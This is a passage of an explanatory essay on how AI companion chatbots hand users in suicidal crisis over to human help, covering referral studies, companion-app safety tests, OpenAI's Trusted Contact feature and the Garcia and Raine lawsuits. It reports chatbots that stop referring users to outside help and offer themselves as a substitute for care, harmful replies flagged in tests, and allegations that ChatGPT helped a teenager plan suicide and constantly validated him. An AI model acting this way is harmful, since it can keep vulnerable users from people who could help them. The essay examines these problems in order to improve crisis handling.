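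Chatbots that stopped referring the user to other people sooner were also much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. One told the user, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That might greatly comfort a frightened person, but it also offers constant availability in place of the help the user has just refused. Because the study used a scripted user, it can't show whether such a reply makes a real person less likely to call anyone.

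In all five product lines where the researchers tested two versions, the newer one stopped referring users to outside help sooner. This is consistent with OpenAI's reports of safer answers, since a model can get better at avoiding harmful replies while recommending that help less persistently. The researchers tested the models through developer interfaces, without the extra instructions and safety features that a consumer app may add.

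### Tests of companion apps

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the public versions of Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general chatbots. An AI model played six people in 960 conversations, half of them with suicidal thoughts and half with an explicit plan. Another model graded the replies.

At the earlier stage, before the user had a plan, coverage of crisis referral was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general chatbots. The companion apps did listen without judging, though less often than the general chatbots. They gave about two replies per conversation that took the place of professional care at the earlier stage, and nearly six once the user had a plan, which is when a handoff matters most.

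A chatbot can detect danger and still respond harmfully. Grok 4.3 detected the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet the grading model flagged harmful behaviour at least five times in 82.5% of them, sometimes more than once in the same reply. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did far better, with at least five flags in 17% and 10% of conversations respectively. All these products were available at any hour, so the large gaps between them must come from something else, such as training or product design. For a user in crisis at night, which chatbot they use may matter more than its constant availability.

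The law does not require systems to pass such tests. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, a commentary on companion regulation, criticises the rules for not requiring evidence that a system can reliably recognise warning signs and refer people to help.

### Consent and connection

Even a well-worded offer leads nowhere if the user says no, or says yes and nobody answers. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which began rolling out in May 2026, tries to deal with both problems by getting consent in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains the procedure:

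1. An adult user nominates another adult, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up and a suggestion to check in. It includes no transcript.

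The conversation starters give the user a chance to make contact first, and the human reviewers should catch many of the software's false alarms. But the feature only helps people who set it up while they were well enough to think of it, and it doesn't help those with no close friends to nominate, who may need a handoff most. Either the user or the person they nominated can also withdraw at any time.

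Handoffs can also be too slow for somebody in immediate danger, since even a quick human review may take an hour. Unlike the companion, a trusted contact is not always available and may not read a text sent at two in the morning until breakfast. A helpline open all night would cover that gap better, provided it has enough staff to answer.

Teenagers' accounts differ in that parents who have linked their own account can receive alerts. A parent is more likely to be in the house, but in some cases is also more likely to be the cause of the distress.

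### Whether people follow referrals

OpenAI's announcements report how often its models respond as intended, but not how many users then called a helpline or spoke to a friend. The company could at least count clicks on a helpline link.

Evidence from other settings is discouraging. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide called it. Many patients who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis never attend their follow-up appointments. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes to doing so but, on average, not their behaviour. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to seek help.

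Some people who searched online were presumably in no danger and did not need to call. A referral that only one person in twenty follows may still be worth showing, since it takes so little effort to show.

Companions probably have more room to improve at persuading users in danger to contact somebody than at detecting the danger, because first referrals from general chatbots are already almost universal. Suppose 1,000 users are in danger. The companion recognises 900 of them, a quarter of those (225) agree to contact somebody, and 80% of that group (180) get through. Raising recognition from 90% to 99% would produce 18 more conversations with a person, while raising agreement from 25% to 35% would produce 72 more. These rates are invented, and the real ones may be quite different.

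The last step is follow-up. If the man calls a helpline at 1:30 a.m. and gives up after ten minutes on hold, that won't reach the companion unless he comes back and tells it. The companion could ask the next day how the call went, and suggest another route if it went badly. Following up may become harder for under-18s in California from July 2027, when memory of earlier conversations and push notifications will be off by default.

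### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Hers was the first of several lawsuits in which families alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged suicide or caused psychological harm. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle on undisclosed terms, with no admission of liability in the court filings. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026). The settlement doesn't establish whether a chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

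Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide and was "drawing him away from his real-life support system" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing described by Insurance Journal (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people and been ignored. The family's lawyer called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else.

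The Raine case is now part of a coordinated group in San Francisco. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 lawsuits as of 1 December 2026. One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to stricter liability, or a service. Three of the five early wrongful-death claims listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) concern the deaths of adults, the oldest aged 48.

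These lawsuits are weak evidence about the effects of constant access. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* describes ChatGPT as "always helpful and available, and above all else, always validating". This combines availability with agreement, and a court could find the design defective without deciding whether constant availability contributed to the harm. Chat logs could show when the conversations took place and how long they lasted, but not what a desperate person would have done, or whether they would have survived, if the chatbot had been unavailable at night.

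If OpenAI's count is accurate, more than 100 referrals did not bring Adam Raine effective help. The count doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote in its other messages, which is what the family's case is about. If people really had ignored his appeals, telling him again to talk to someone he trusted would have been poor advice.

### Privacy, trust and capacity

Stronger handoffs require someone to know more about the user. Trusted Contact depends on software that monitors conversations and staff who review some of them, but many people confide in a companion because no human is listening. Some might respond by hiding their worst thoughts or moving to an app that doesn't look for them. In 2025, OpenAI cited users' privacy as its reason for not reporting self-harm cases to the police. Asking for consent beforehand and not sharing transcripts should limit the loss of trust, but measuring that loss would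 require a study of what users disclose before and after such a feature is introduced.

Referrals also create work for helplines. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users in one country, it refers the 0.15% (15,000 people) who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and one in ten of them phones. The helpline would receive 1,500 extra calls a week. Lifeline Australia received about 17,000 calls a week in 2014 and missed roughly one in six, so 1,500 more would have increased its calls by 9% when it was already short of staff. The true increase would be smaller if many of these people would have phoned anyway. AI companies could reasonably help to pay for the calls their referrals generate.

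Some users have already sought help from other people. They may have waited months for a therapist, or told a parent who didn't believe them. A standard referral can feel like another rejection, especially if the companion then refuses to discuss the subject. It would be more useful for the companion to ask what went wrong last time and offer something different, such as a text line for someone who hates phone calls.

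### Staying available after a handoff

The companion can stay in the conversation after a handoff brings in a person. It could keep the man company while he waits for the helpline to answer, or help him phrase what he wants to say. OpenAI's published examples of good replies include one to a user with frightening delusions, which suggests a doctor, a friend or 988 and then continues, "Let's keep talking."

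Ending access at that moment would also punish the user for mentioning suicide, and they would quickly learn not to mention it again. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, lawyers for families suing the company told Fortune they worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young users who had become emotionally dependent.

The opposite risk is that the companion is so comforting that the user never makes the call. Another of OpenAI's model replies, written for a user who prefers AI to people, encourages human contact but also promises, "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud". A lonely user could easily hear only the promise. A companion could lower this risk while staying available, for instance by stopping any role-play, asking what makes calling difficult and returning to the referral later in the conversation.

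Researchers could test this without denying anyone access. When users first refuse to call someone, the companion could offer to keep talking to them or, for a randomly chosen group, make the same offer and also help with whatever stops them from calling. Researchers would then record whether users reached a person within the next few days. Because both groups would have the same access, the trial would show how to run a companion that is always available, but not whether it should always be available.
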